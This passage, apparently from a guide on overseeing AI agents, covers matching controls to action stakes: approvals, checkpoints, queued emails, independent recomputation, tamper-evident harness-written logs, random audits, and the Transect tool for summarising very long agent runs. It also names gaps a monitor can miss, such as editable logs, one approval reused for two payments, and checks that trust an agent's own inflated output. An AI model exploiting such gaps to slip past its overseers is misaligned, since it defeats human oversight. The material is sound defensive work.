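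### Choosing controls by the harm an action could do

No monitor is reliable enough to check every step alone, so the strictest controls should go where a missed failure would do the most damage. Partnership on AI proposes judging this by the stakes of an agent's actions, how easily someone can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing and combining tools freely or remembering things between sessions. Monitoring can also cost about as much as running the agent, which is another reason not to apply every control everywhere.

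For the sales agent, the controls might look like this:

| Action | Stakes | Reversible | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the orders table | Low | Nothing to reverse | Record the query and result |
| Create `q3_orders` | Medium, because later work depends on it | Yes | Save a checkpoint and count the rows |
| Email the report | Medium | No | A person approves the recipients and final text |
| Order stock from the forecast | High | Often not | A person approves, after a separate check of the forecast |

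The person who approves an action needs evidence about the work behind it. A prompt that contains only "Send the report?" makes it easy to approve without checking. A better prompt also shows the recipients, the report's total, the figure on the finance dashboard and the 4% difference between those two numbers. Approval requests also need to be rare enough that people still read them.

Each approval should cover one exact action. If the agent changes a report after the user approves it, the harness should request approval again. Shah and Kathrotia recommend recording an identifier for each approval and how many times the agent has used it, so that one approval can't authorise two payments.

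For reversible work, the harness can save a checkpoint before the agent changes anything important. Restoring only the conversation leaves the altered files in place. The computer running the model may also keep calculations from the abandoned steps. In an audit that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these stored calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text had been removed from the context. Rebuilding the calculations fixed every case.

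A rollback can't recall a sent email, so the harness can hold outgoing actions in a queue while other checks run. This approach reduced irreversible mistakes in another cited study. Holding the sales report for ten minutes, for example, would leave time to recalculate its total.

That check should go back to the original orders, apply the company's own definition of a sale and compare the result with the agent's total. If it instead adds up `q3_orders`, which the agent produced, it will get the same inflated total and approve the report. Neither this check nor a row count needs a language model, so a confident explanation in the agent's reasoning can't affect the result.

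The log must contain enough information to show whether the agent followed the rules. Researchers replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker, but the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The checker couldn't determine whether an approval had come before an action, so it could only flag risky types of action. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness write these records itself in a store the agent can't edit, and link each record to the previous one so that later changes are detectable.

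A person should also audit a random sample of runs, including ones that raised no alarm. Suppose the sales agent completes 1,000 runs a week, 1% of them have a hidden problem, and the auditor reads 50. The chance of finding at least one bad run is about 39% a week, so the first discovery takes two and a half weeks on average. If the problem happens only once, the auditor has a 5% chance of reading that run. For rare, serious problems, it is better to review every run that contains an irreversible action.

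### Reading logs that are too long to read

Some runs are too long to audit in full even once. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an AI research project in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 made 554 tool calls and started 79 other agents. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, which would take about 650 hours to read at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The other agents produced 89% of the tokens, so someone who read only the main agent's log would miss most of the work.

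Transect, an open-source tool from AISI and Meridian Labs, turns an agent's run into a timeline with links to the original log. Ordinary software extracts facts such as token use, messages from people and when the harness compacted the context. Language models then divide the run into phases and label each one, using categories the reviewer defined beforehand. If the agent's behaviour changes soon after a compaction, the reviewer can open the log at both points and check whether a lost instruction explains the change.

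In the research run, the timeline showed a lot of routine operation and paper writing but little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. This pattern would be hard to see in the finished paper or in a small sample of steps from the log.

The extracted facts are more reliable than the labels. Pilditch and colleagues have several models label the same passage, or one model label it repeatedly, and record how often the labels agree. Labels that agree can still be wrong, since the models may share a misunderstanding. Transect also labels the helper agents by their instructions, which may differ from what they did. A reviewer looking for a missing filter still has to open the original query. Transect can shorten an investigation, but it works on completed runs, so it can't stop an action in progress.
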